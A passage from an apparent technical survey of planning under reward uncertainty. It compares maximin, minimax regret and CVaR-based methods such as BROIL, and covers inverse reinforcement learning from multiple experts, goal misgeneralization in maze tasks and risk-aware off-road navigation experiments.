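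When the agent learned from both experts, its range widened to the right. Expert B must have spent at least about 250 steps at the yellow block to earn over 1,000 points. If passing yellow were harmful, the expert would have lost points at each of those steps and done much worse than a cart that balanced elsewhere. With no discounting and $\varepsilon = 25$, for example, the weight on yellow could not be lower than about −0.1.

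The agent has now learned that yellow does little or no harm, but not that it is good. Expert B's behaviour is also consistent with a weight of zero on yellow, since a cart can balance as well at the yellow block as anywhere else. A worst-case planner therefore has little reason left to avoid the block but still no reason to seek it out, so it may still miss much of the extra reward.

The exact theory doesn't cover the cart-pole experiment, because the agent planned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that might not find the best policy. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for approximate planners, but only if the designer can make the planner's error as small as necessary, which Q-learning doesn't allow.

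### How much more experts can reveal

In their paper on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli suggest judging whether an agent needs more evidence by calculating the largest loss that the most cautious choice could still lead to under some plausible reward. If this worst-case loss is too large, the designer should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. With Expert A alone, the worst-case loss would be large for a cart that avoided yellow, because yellow might be worth a lot.

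Observing experts in different environments can sometimes determine the reward almost completely. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. It gives an exact test, based on the transition probabilities and discount factors, for whether two such experts determine the reward up to an added constant. Two experts in the same environment can be enough if they discount the future differently.

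They also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the state includes something that evolves entirely by itself, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days would add the same amount to every policy's score, so no expert's behaviour could reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless while the weather stays outside the agent's control, because the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

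Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine reward sets of the same kind from several imperfect demonstrators in one environment. They prove that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set if it spends enough time on actions that nobody has demonstrated before and its $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best one by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled demonstrations, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues then select a single reward from the set, so their results support combining experts but don't test planning for the worst case.

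### Choosing ε

A larger $\varepsilon$ lets more rewards into the set, so every policy's lowest score either falls or stays the same. In the two-route example, it works out as follows:

| ε | Smallest share on the first reward | Top route's lowest score | Bottom route's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 70 | 90 |

If the designer trusts the expert completely, the two routes tie. If the designer has any doubt about the expert, the bottom route is better. But setting $\varepsilon$ too small can exclude the true reward. If Expert B had passed a harmful block by mistake and the designer had set $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the agent would have concluded that the block was safe.

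The effect of $\varepsilon$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the expert falls 50 points short of the optimum under some reward and $\varepsilon$ is 25, halving all the weights makes that reward consistent. So for any positive $\varepsilon$, the set contains a scaled-down copy of every reward function, including ones that reward the opposite of what the expert wants. Demonstrations only limit how large the weights of such rewards can be.

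A reward of zero everywhere also always passes the test, so unless something else restricts the weights, no policy can guarantee more than zero points. An agent that could avoid every feature by doing nothing would then have no reason to act. The two-route example avoids this problem because it only allows averages of two positive rewards. In other tasks the designer has to fix part of the reward, such as the point for keeping the pole upright, or require that some policy earns a positive amount. Kim and colleagues exclude the zero reward by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but this still allows a reward that is the same everywhere, which doesn't favour any policy over another.

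Kim and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows how good the demonstrators are, one can start with a large $\varepsilon$ and lower it gradually while checking the learned behaviour on validation tasks. This requires some way to judge that behaviour without knowing the true reward. Lowering $\varepsilon$ also can't make the agent avoid the red terrain any less, because the terrain's weight can be anything from −1 to 1 at every value of $\varepsilon$.

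## Minimising the largest regret instead of maximising the smallest reward

A maximin planner with a large reward set may optimise only for the harshest reward in it. This is most wasteful when no policy could do well under that reward.

Suppose a delivery robot must go out on either a full round of ten streets or a short round of four. Under reward A, it earns 5 points for each street it serves. Under reward B, nobody wants the parcels, so the robot loses 5 points for going out and another half a point for each street it serves.

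| Round | Score under A | Score under B | Lowest score | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Short | 20 | −7 | −7 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Maximin picks the short round, which gives up 30 points under A to save 3 under B. The choice depends only on the rewards under B, even though the robot does badly under B whatever it chooses.

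Regan and Boutilier, in work they first presented in 2009, instead choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A harsh reward then counts against a policy only if some other policy would have scored higher under it. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proposed the same rule. It solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w \in W}\ \left[\max_{\pi'} w \cdot \mu(\pi') - w \cdot \mu(\pi)\right].$$

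The expression in brackets is the regret of $\pi$ under $w$. In the example, this rule picks the full round. A lottery that picks the full round ten times out of eleven does slightly better, with a regret of about 2.7 under either reward.

If the policy that minimises the largest regret has a largest regret of $\delta$, it may still score badly under some rewards in the set, but no other policy would score more than $\delta$ points higher under any of them. The two rules agree when the best achievable score is the same under every reward, because a policy's regret is then that fixed score minus its own score.

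### Shifting a reward and rescaling it

Under B, both rounds include the 5-point loss for going out. If going out earned 45 points instead, the scores under B would be 40 and 43, and maximin would switch to the full round. The regrets would not change, because adding a constant to every policy's score under one reward raises the best score and the chosen policy's score equally. The regret rule therefore needs no separate reference point like the one needed in Lavaland.

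The constant must be the same for every policy, though. A bonus of 1 point per step meets this condition if every run has the same number of steps. If a run ends when the robot reaches its target, policies that take longer to get there earn a larger total bonus, which changes the regrets.

Rescaling a reward, however, can change the choice. Multiplying B by 20 leaves the short round the better choice under B, but raises the full round's regret there from 3 to 60. A robot that must choose one round outright now picks the short one, and the best lottery gives the full round a probability of only one third. Somebody still has to decide how a point under one reward compares with a point under another.

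### Why regret is harder to compute

With a finite list of rewards and known transitions, minimising the largest regret is about as easy as maximin. The planner first computes the best score under each reward, then solves one linear program.

Minimax regret becomes hard to compute when the reward set is continuous, such as one defined by upper and lower bounds on each of $k$ reward values. For a given policy, maximin only requires finding the reward that gives the lowest score, which is a linear problem. Finding the largest regret requires choosing a reward together with the best policy for it, and the regret contains the product of these two unknowns. The largest regret always occurs at some corner of the reward set, but 50 bounded values give $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$. Xu and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

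Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by adding rewards as they need them:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret over a short list of rewards.
2. Search the whole reward set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the value from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the reward to the list and repeat.

In the delivery example, a planner that starts with only A picks the full round. The search finds a regret of 3 under B, so the planner adds B and moves to the ten-in-eleven lottery. No reward gives that lottery a regret above 2.7, so the planner stops.

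Step 2 takes most of the time. It is a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, there is one yes-or-no unknown for every action in every state. Letting these unknowns take fractional values makes the step much faster, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10% on small random tasks. But this shortcut can miss the worst reward and make a policy look safer than it is.

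### Using policies that are best for some reward

The opponent always compares the robot's policy with one that is optimal for some reward in the set. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) compute these policies beforehand. Then, instead of running the mixed integer search, they solve a small linear program for each policy to find the reward that gives it the greatest advantage over the robot's current policy. On tasks with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time, not counting the time spent computing the policies.

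To find them, the algorithm takes a policy it already has, changes one action in one state, and looks for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward to the list.

The number of policies the method finds depends mainly on how many separate numbers make up the reward. In tasks with 64 states, it found an average of about 2 policies when the reward had two numbers and about 6,100 when the reward had eight. The average time to find them all rose from about a second to over 22 hours.

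A partial list of policies can be enough. If leaving some policies out lowers the best available score by at most $e$ points under any reward, the planner's largest regret is within $2e$ of the smallest possible. With 256 states and six reward numbers, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Generating them took under two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second. In a follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier warn that the full list is generally long enough to cancel much of its benefit, so they add and remove policies while questioning the user.

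Another shortcut is to let the opponent change the rewards at every step, much like the per-step rule in Lavaland. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) do this for tasks with uncertain costs and transitions. They acknowledge that the shortcut makes the agent too cautious when the uncertainties are linked, but say it is exact when the uncertainties are independent.

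A small case contradicts this if the agent may randomise. Suppose the agent has two actions, each independently worth either 0 or 1. Choosing between them by coin toss limits its expected regret to 0.5. But an opponent who sets the rewards after seeing the action can always make the other action better by 1, so the per-step calculation gives a regret of 1. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainties about transitions are independent.

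Researchers still use regret to measure loss. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recommends several actions at each decision and limits the regret of every policy that chooses only from them.

### Asking only the questions that matter

Regan and Boutilier calculated regret mainly to decide what to ask a user. Their system starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It then asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least $b$?", with $b$ halfway between the bounds, so each answer halves the interval.

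They compared two ways of choosing the question. The first is to always ask about the widest interval. The second is to multiply each interval's width by how often the robot's current policy, or the opponent's, takes that action in that state, and ask about the interval with the largest product. If neither policy ever takes the action in that state, the answer can't reduce the current regret.

The first test used 20 random tasks, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the targeted questions, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal under the true reward after fewer than 50, and the system needed the remaining questions to prove it. It never asked about most of the rewards and left 68% of the original uncertainty. Asking about the widest interval left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

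The second test was an allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a system divides three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes. The largest regret and the true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The system asked questions about 12% of the 900 rewards, compared with 68% for a maximin planner that chose questions in the same targeted way. The researchers estimated the largest regret with the fast approximation, which can understate it. The fall in true regret is firmer evidence, because they could calculate true regret from the reward that generated the answers.

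Policies chosen by regret also had much lower true regret than maximin policies. Better questions could explain some of this, but the widest-interval strategy produces the same questions under either planning rule, so any difference there must come from the rule. Although maximin maximises the lowest score, the regret planner with targeted questions guaranteed a higher lowest score than either maximin planner, except early on, because its questions had ruled out more of the rewards that mattered.

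These tests favour regret in some respects. The simulated user never made a mistake, and the true reward always lay within the bounds. The random tasks also had no hidden catastrophe comparable to lava, so they measure the drawbacks of caution better than its benefits.

The savings are also specific to the task. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret over one set of policies does not mean the system has learned the user's preferences, and that the bound generally doesn't hold for another set. If the servers' demand patterns changed, the 88% of rewards that the system never asked about could start to matter.

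### A mouse that learns to go to the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to choose training environments. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere.

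They compare training a policy for the highest average reward over mazes with training it to make its largest regret in any maze as small as possible. Total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which heading for the wrong goal can lose more than $C$ points. Their first theorem shows that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward pursues the wrong goal in every maze. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward. But if such mazes make up a share $\beta$ of those the mouse meets after training, its average reward there is more than $\beta C$ below that of the best policy.

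Their second theorem shows that if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, the policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy on any mixture of the mazes. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible largest regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum in any maze, however rare.

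The theorems compare policies that meet unequally strict standards. A policy within 0.01 of the best average can fail completely in 1% of mazes, whereas one within 0.01 of the lowest achievable maximum regret must behave almost perfectly in every maze. The first theorem also shows only that a bad policy is possible, not that training will find it, so much of the argument depends on the experiments.

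The researchers tested three tasks on 13-by-13 grids: the corner maze, a task with a dish that usually held the cheese, and a task with keys that open chests, where an agent might learn to collect keys for their own sake. They varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training drew mazes at random from this mixture. The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes on which the agent had high estimated regret and trained on those more often. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also made edited copies of these mazes.

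In the corner and key tasks, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of mazes revealed the difference between it and the right one. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. With all the regret methods, agents learned the right goal in the corner task at 1%. ACCEL was highly robust in every task at every share of such mazes above zero, but only when the researchers supplied the exact best score for each maze.

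In practice, that score is usually unknown. The other estimator used the best result the agent had ever achieved on the maze, which understates regret if the agent has never done well there. In the key task, an agent is unlikely to open the few chests by luck, and ACCEL with this estimator did worse than ordinary training. Regret methods also failed when revealing mazes were too rare for the adversary to find. If training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them.

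The same study tried maximin, with an adversary that chose the mazes where the agent scored lowest. About 80% of the mazes in its store were typically unsolvable, with the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner mazes. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Every policy scores zero on an unsolvable maze, so a maximin adversary favours it. Its regret is also zero, so the regret methods quickly discard it.

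### An adversary that picks mazes, not rewards

The adversary in this study picks environments, not reward functions, and the reward for cheese is fixed and correct throughout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward signal is reliable even in the rare mazes, and they cite "Inverse Reward Design" on why a real reward signal might be wrong there.

If Alice's reward gives lava a value of zero, an adversary that measures regret by her reward will pick maps where the robot wastes steps going round lava. Training on those maps would make the robot better at crossing the lava. The method could therefore worsen the mistake that the Lavaland planner was meant to guard against.

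The strong guarantee doesn't transfer either, because the mouse can see which maze it is in and adapt, while the delivery robot can't see whether A or B is true. No policy suits both, so the robot's largest regret can't fall below 2.7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker result for agents that can't see which environment they are in. If some regret is unavoidable in the worst case, the rule gives the agent no reason to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere, so the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. They suggest a stricter rule that goes on to improve the remaining cases, similar to the one Syed used to explain MWAL's choice among tied policies.

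The study is good evidence that a maximin adversary can ruin training by choosing cases in which no agent could succeed. It does not test whether minimising regret is a safe way to plan when the reward itself is uncertain.

### Caution about missing the gold

The square that might hold lava or gold is a better test of that question. Going round it loses 2 points, and the square is worth −10 if it holds lava and +10 if it holds gold.

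| Choice | Regret if lava | Regret if gold | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Go round | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A maximin robot goes round. A robot that minimises its largest regret crosses if it must pick one route, and crosses 60% of the time if it may randomise. With these values, it would often have driven into the lava in Lavaland. In Huang and colleagues' cart-pole task, minimising the largest regret could have given the agent a reason to try the yellow block, whereas maximin gave it none.

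Minimising regret therefore removes one kind of conservatism, the sacrifice of a good outcome to improve slightly on a hopeless one. In other cases, it replaces caution about harm with caution about missing out on reward. Maximin depends on the lowest value that the designer allows for unfamiliar terrain, but regret also depends on the highest, so the designer has to guess both. If lava could be worth −100, the robot limited to one route would go round, but if gold could also be worth 200, it would cross again.

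Regret also depends on which other options exist. Suppose the delivery robot could also do a round in the next town, worth −100 under A and 30 under B. The best score under B is now 30, so the full round's largest regret rises to 40 and the short round's to 37. Adding this option makes a robot limited to one round switch from the full round to the short one, even though it doesn't choose the round in the next town.

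Minimising the largest regret also does not rule out disaster. With lava at −100 and gold at +10, the lottery that minimises the largest regret still crosses the square about 11% of the time. A designer who cannot accept that risk has to forbid the crossing separately or give lava a much lower value.

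## Blending the average with the worst cases in Bayesian robust imitation

Maximin and minimax regret both ignore how probable each reward function is. An agent that has a posterior can instead give improbable rewards less influence without discarding them. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, picks the policy that maximises

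$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_w\left[w \cdot \mu(\pi)\right] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[w \cdot \mu(\pi)\right].$$

The first term is the policy's average score over the posterior. The second is its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior, so $\alpha = 0.95$ means the worst 5%. Which rewards count as the worst depends on the policy. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent maximises expected reward, and with $\lambda = 0$ it maximises only the CVaR. The posterior can come from demonstrations or from a designer's proxy reward, as in inverse reward design.

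*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) had already let a robot plan for the worst, the average or the best of the preferences that fitted people's corrections. BROIL adds a continuous range of settings between the worst and the average.

### The shortcut and the detour again

The delivery robot's shortcut scores 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The detour always scores 4.

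| Tail | Shortcut's CVaR | Detour's CVaR | The shortcut wins if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −20 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Worst 20% | −5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Worst 50% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The worst 20% of the shortcut's cases are half disasters and half ordinary deliveries, so they average −5. A robot with $\lambda = 0.8$ would take the detour if it averaged over the worst 10% and the shortcut if it averaged over the worst 20%.

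CVaR can also be described as a game against an opponent who shifts probability towards bad rewards. This opponent is weaker than the one in maximin because it can multiply each reward's probability by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. With a 20% tail, it can raise the probability of disaster from 10% to 50%. BROIL's caution in this example is equivalent to overstating the probability of disaster. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the robot acts as if that probability were 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%, or 20%, which is where a robot maximising expected reward would switch to the detour. The other threshold, 0.89, also gives 20%.

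Because the opponent is limited, CVaR can average a rare disaster with better outcomes. If the disaster had a probability of 1%, the shortcut's worst 10% of cases would average 7, and even a robot with $\lambda = 0$ would take it. That robot would switch to the detour only if the disaster scored below −50. Maximin would choose the detour in either case.

Like maximin, CVaR depends on where each reward's zero is set. With $\lambda = 0$ and a 10% tail, this robot also switches to the shortcut under the recoding of the unfamiliar strip that made the maximin robot switch.

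### Why a percentile is harder to optimise

Value at risk uses a single percentile of the scores, so it ignores how bad the scores below that percentile are. If the disaster had a probability of 5%, the shortcut's 10th-percentile score would be 10 whether the disaster lost 20 points or 20 million.

Value at risk is also hard to optimise. With 20 equally likely rewards and a 10% tail, the planner can ignore any two rewards and maximise the lowest score over the other 18, which gives 190 possible pairs to ignore. With 2,000 rewards it can ignore any 200, which gives more than $10^{280}$ choices. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts that Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proved the problem NP-hard for general reward distributions but tractable if the uncertainty is Gaussian. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out that the Gaussian method still needs the precise distribution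 as input.

CVaR avoids the choice of which rewards to disregard. For sampled weightings $w_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, it equals

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \left[\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_i p_i \max\left(0,\ \sigma - w_i \cdot \mu(\pi)\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is a cutoff, and the sum adds up the policy's shortfall below this cutoff under each reward. For the shortcut with a 20% tail, the best cutoff is 10. The shortfall is 30 under reward B, which has probability 0.1, so the formula gives 10 − (0.1 × 30)/0.2 = −5.

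The planner can choose the cutoff and the policy together. It treats each shortfall as an extra unknown that must be at least zero and at least $\sigma - w_i \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The objective and constraints are then linear in the discounted time spent on each action in each state, so the problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved it for a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. This excludes the time to sample the posterior, which typically requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

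### When to replace a machine's parts

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, using a prior over rewards. A factory machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but might be very expensive, increasingly so as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the tail held 20 of them.

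With $\lambda = 1$, the agent never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and randomised whether to replace them in the second and third stages. Randomising can help because the costs of the two actions are separately uncertain, so a mixture limits the loss from either. Policies for intermediate values of $\lambda$ had slightly lower expected reward than the $\lambda = 1$ policy but much better CVaR.

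This study measures both what caution gains and what it gives up, unlike the count of lava squares in Lavaland. However, the tradeoff looks good partly because the researchers chose a prior with low average costs and long tails.

### Through the red cell or round it

In the second study, an agent observes one demonstration on a small grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stays on white and heads for the exit in the bottom right corner. This suggests that red is worse than white but doesn't show how much worse. From the top right, which the demonstrator never visited, the quickest way out crosses red.

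Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior, set $\alpha$ to 0.95 and tried two versions of BROIL. One uses the policy's absolute score, as above. The other first subtracts the demonstrator's score under each reward, as Syed and Schapire's game does. Brown and colleagues call the difference "baseline regret", although it compares the policy with the demonstrator and not with the best possible policy.

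At $\lambda = 0$, the version that used absolute scores took a shortcut through a red cell, while the version that used the margin over the demonstrator avoided red cells completely.

As a simplified example, suppose the short route crosses one red cell and two white ones, while the long route and the demonstrator's route each cross six white cells. Two rewards are plausible, and the tail is small enough to contain only the worse one.

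| Route | White loses 4, red 6 | White loses 1, red 5 | Lowest score | Lowest margin over the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | −7 | −14 | −1 |
| Long | −24 | −6 | −24 | 0 |

If the agent's performance is measured in absolute terms, the worst case is that every cell carries a large penalty, so the agent leaves quickly, even though this means crossing one red cell. If performance is measured relative to the demonstrator, penalties on white cells don't put the agent at a disadvantage, because the demonstrator crossed white cells too. The worst case is then that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the agent goes around the red cells.

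A user therefore can't tell from $\lambda = 0$ alone whether the robot will enter doubtful terrain. At $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the demonstrator's average score doesn't affect the choice, so the two versions agree, and both cut through red. Most people would probably call the margin version the cautious one here, but if white cells really carried a large penalty, it would lose a lot of reward by copying a demonstrator who had no better route. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL's policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

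The absolute version also differed from the demonstration in one state. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the moderate value of $\beta$ they used in the inference, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a much larger $\beta$, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

### A comparison that BROIL could not lose

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, the linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game, and with maximum-entropy imitation, which matches the expert's average feature totals while keeping behaviour as random as possible. LPAL avoided red but often wandered before leaving the grid. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL had a higher expected score and a higher CVaR than either.

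They measured those scores on the same posterior that BROIL used for planning. BROIL maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, so no other policy could have beaten it on both, and only the size of the gap is informative, not the ranking. A test with a separate true reward would have shown whether planning on this posterior helps when the posterior is wrong.

The version of LPAL in this comparison was also at a disadvantage because Brown and colleagues allowed weights of either sign, so no method was given advance information about which features were good. LPAL therefore had to match the demonstrator on every feature, which explains much of the wandering. Specifying that both colours had negative weights would have given LPAL an incentive to leave quickly.

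CVaR can fail completely when the distribution it relies on is wrong or overconfident. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests this on a grid where the short route crosses a hazard that the agent has rarely observed. An agent that minimised CVaR under a single estimated model drove into the hazard while it had too few observations of it. A second agent applied the same rule to a set of plausible distributions and avoided the hazard throughout. Unlike the single estimate, BROIL's posterior represents uncertainty about the reward, but BROIL still takes the posterior's probabilities as given. Brown and colleagues state that their algorithm "does not guarantee safety".

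### Policy gradients for larger tasks

The linear program requires a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, trains a neural-network policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward.
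3. Find the cutoff $\sigma$ and identify the rewards in the policy's tail.
4. Adjust the policy to make actions that scored well more likely, with extra weight on the tail rewards.

The method multiplies the probability of each reward in the tail by $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$, and that of any other reward by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a tail reward counts 21 times as much as an equally probable reward outside the tail. The method needs more computation than ordinary training but no extra runs.

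Javed and colleagues first supplied the reward distribution themselves in three simulated tasks:

- In CartPole, the reward is the cart's position times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2, so the left of the track is better on average and the middle is safer.
- In a navigation task, a grey area is worth 5 points on average but has a 5% chance of being worth −500.
- In Reacher, a robot arm has an 80% chance of a bonus for entering a red region and a 10% chance of a penalty.

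Lowering $\lambda$ made the policies more cautious in all three tasks. But training became unstable when $\lambda$ was near zero, and in the navigation task the policy trained with $\lambda = 0$ had a lower expected score and a lower CVaR than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$. A smoother measure of risk gave similar results.

These three tests can't show what CVaR adds to maximin, because in each one the worst reward was at least as probable as the whole tail. CartPole, for example, had seven equally likely rewards, each with a probability of about 14%, and a tail of 5%. CVaR therefore equaled the lowest score, and the agents were blending the average with maximin.

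### Learning from a few preferences

The later tests give stronger evidence because Javed and colleagues judged behaviour by criteria that did not come from the posterior. The agent inferred a posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations, using a method called Bayesian REX. The most useful baseline used the same inference method but planned with the average reward, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the planning rule.

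| Task and measure | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the forbidden grey area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In TrashBot, a simulated robot had to collect trash on white ground and stay out of a grey border. Three comparisons left it unclear whether people valued the trash or the white ground. The average reward gave the two about equal weight, so the robot could score well without collecting much trash. Some sampled rewards penalised white ground, so a more cautious robot, which also had to do well under those rewards, sought out the trash more actively.

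In Reacher, no demonstration entered the uncertain region, so its weight could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The average weight happened to be positive, so the baseline entered the region. As with Huang and colleagues' red terrain, avoiding the region counted as a success, and the test had no version in which entering it was good.

The third task was the Atari game Boxing, where a player scores by landing punches and loses points by taking them. PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, while the best of five other methods averaged 1.7. Planning for the average reward favoured landing punches and ignored the risk of being hit, whereas PG-BROIL tried to land punches and avoid being hit.

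For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported the best $\lambda$ they found, but a designer could not have identified it this way without knowing the true reward. The reported values were 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for Boxing, so no single setting suited all three. The TrashBot result also varied. In an appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area, more than the average-reward baseline's 1.2 in the main comparison.

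The TrashBot posterior had only 20 sampled rewards. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail was a single sample, so this agent also mixed the average with the lowest sampled score.

### Related methods on real vehicles

All the BROIL and PG-BROIL experiments were simulations, but related methods have driven real vehicles. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of expert driving. Each network predicts the cost of every square on a map around an all-terrain vehicle, and CVaR combines the 16 predictions for each square into one cost.

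This is closer to the per-step rule in Lavaland than to BROIL. The highest costs for different squares can come from different networks, whereas BROIL finds the worst rewards for the whole policy.

On a 1.6-kilometre course, a safety driver intervened as follows:

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on obstacle height | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
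| Learned, optimistic tail | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Learned, average | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, pessimistic tail | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

Learning the costs probably helped, but caution about them did not reduce interventions. The pessimistic vehicle went round patches of grass that the others drove through, so it travelled further and more slowly.

Caution looks more useful in a second system. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues tested it on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. The network predicts a distribution of costs for each square, and the vehicle becomes more cautious as it speeds up. With CVaR, the vehicle had no collisions and one intervention, and averaged 4.49 metres per second. Without CVaR, it had two collisions and averaged 4.79. The vehicle steered round traffic cones, which were not in its training data, when it used CVaR, but planned a path through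 them when it didn't.

Both studies involve few interventions, so small differences may be due to chance. The vehicle also met different surprises in each study. Caution helped with the cones, which were real obstacles, but only lengthened the trip where the doubtful terrain was grass the vehicle could cross.

### Choosing λ and α

Brown and colleagues let the user set $\lambda$ according to their tolerance for risk, and give a driverless car that would not merge onto a busy road as an example of too much caution. But the user can't choose $\lambda$ separately from $\alpha$, as the delivery example shows. Javed and colleagues found that $\lambda$ had little or no effect on behaviour unless $\alpha$ was above 0.8. Triest and colleagues say that how to choose the right level of CVaR is an open problem, since it may depend on speed, surroundings and the operator's preferences.

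*PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire to set the level of caution. The system recommends routes and speeds to people driving an off-road vehicle remotely. It predicts five cost maps, which give five costs for each square. It averages all five for aggressive operators, averages the highest three for neutral ones, and uses only the highest for conservative ones. At their closest point to an obstacle, the conservative routes were 0.62 metres away on average, compared with 0.18 metres for the aggressive routes.

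The recommended routes were about 0.15 metres from the paths that operators had driven when the setting matched the operator, and about 0.6 metres away with the opposite setting. This suggests that the questionnaire partly reflects how people drive, although the comparison used only one aggressive and one conservative operator. The comparison doesn't show that the chosen level is safe. The questions cover operators' confidence in their own control and their preference for speed, so an overconfident operator would get a riskier route over the same ground.

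## Asking the designer when plausible rewards disagree

Asking the designer a question can reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward, whereas choosing a level of caution leaves it unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to handling badly specified rewards. The robot would use the spread of plausible rewards to decide what to ask, and would need to be cautious only until the designer answered.

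### What an answer is worth

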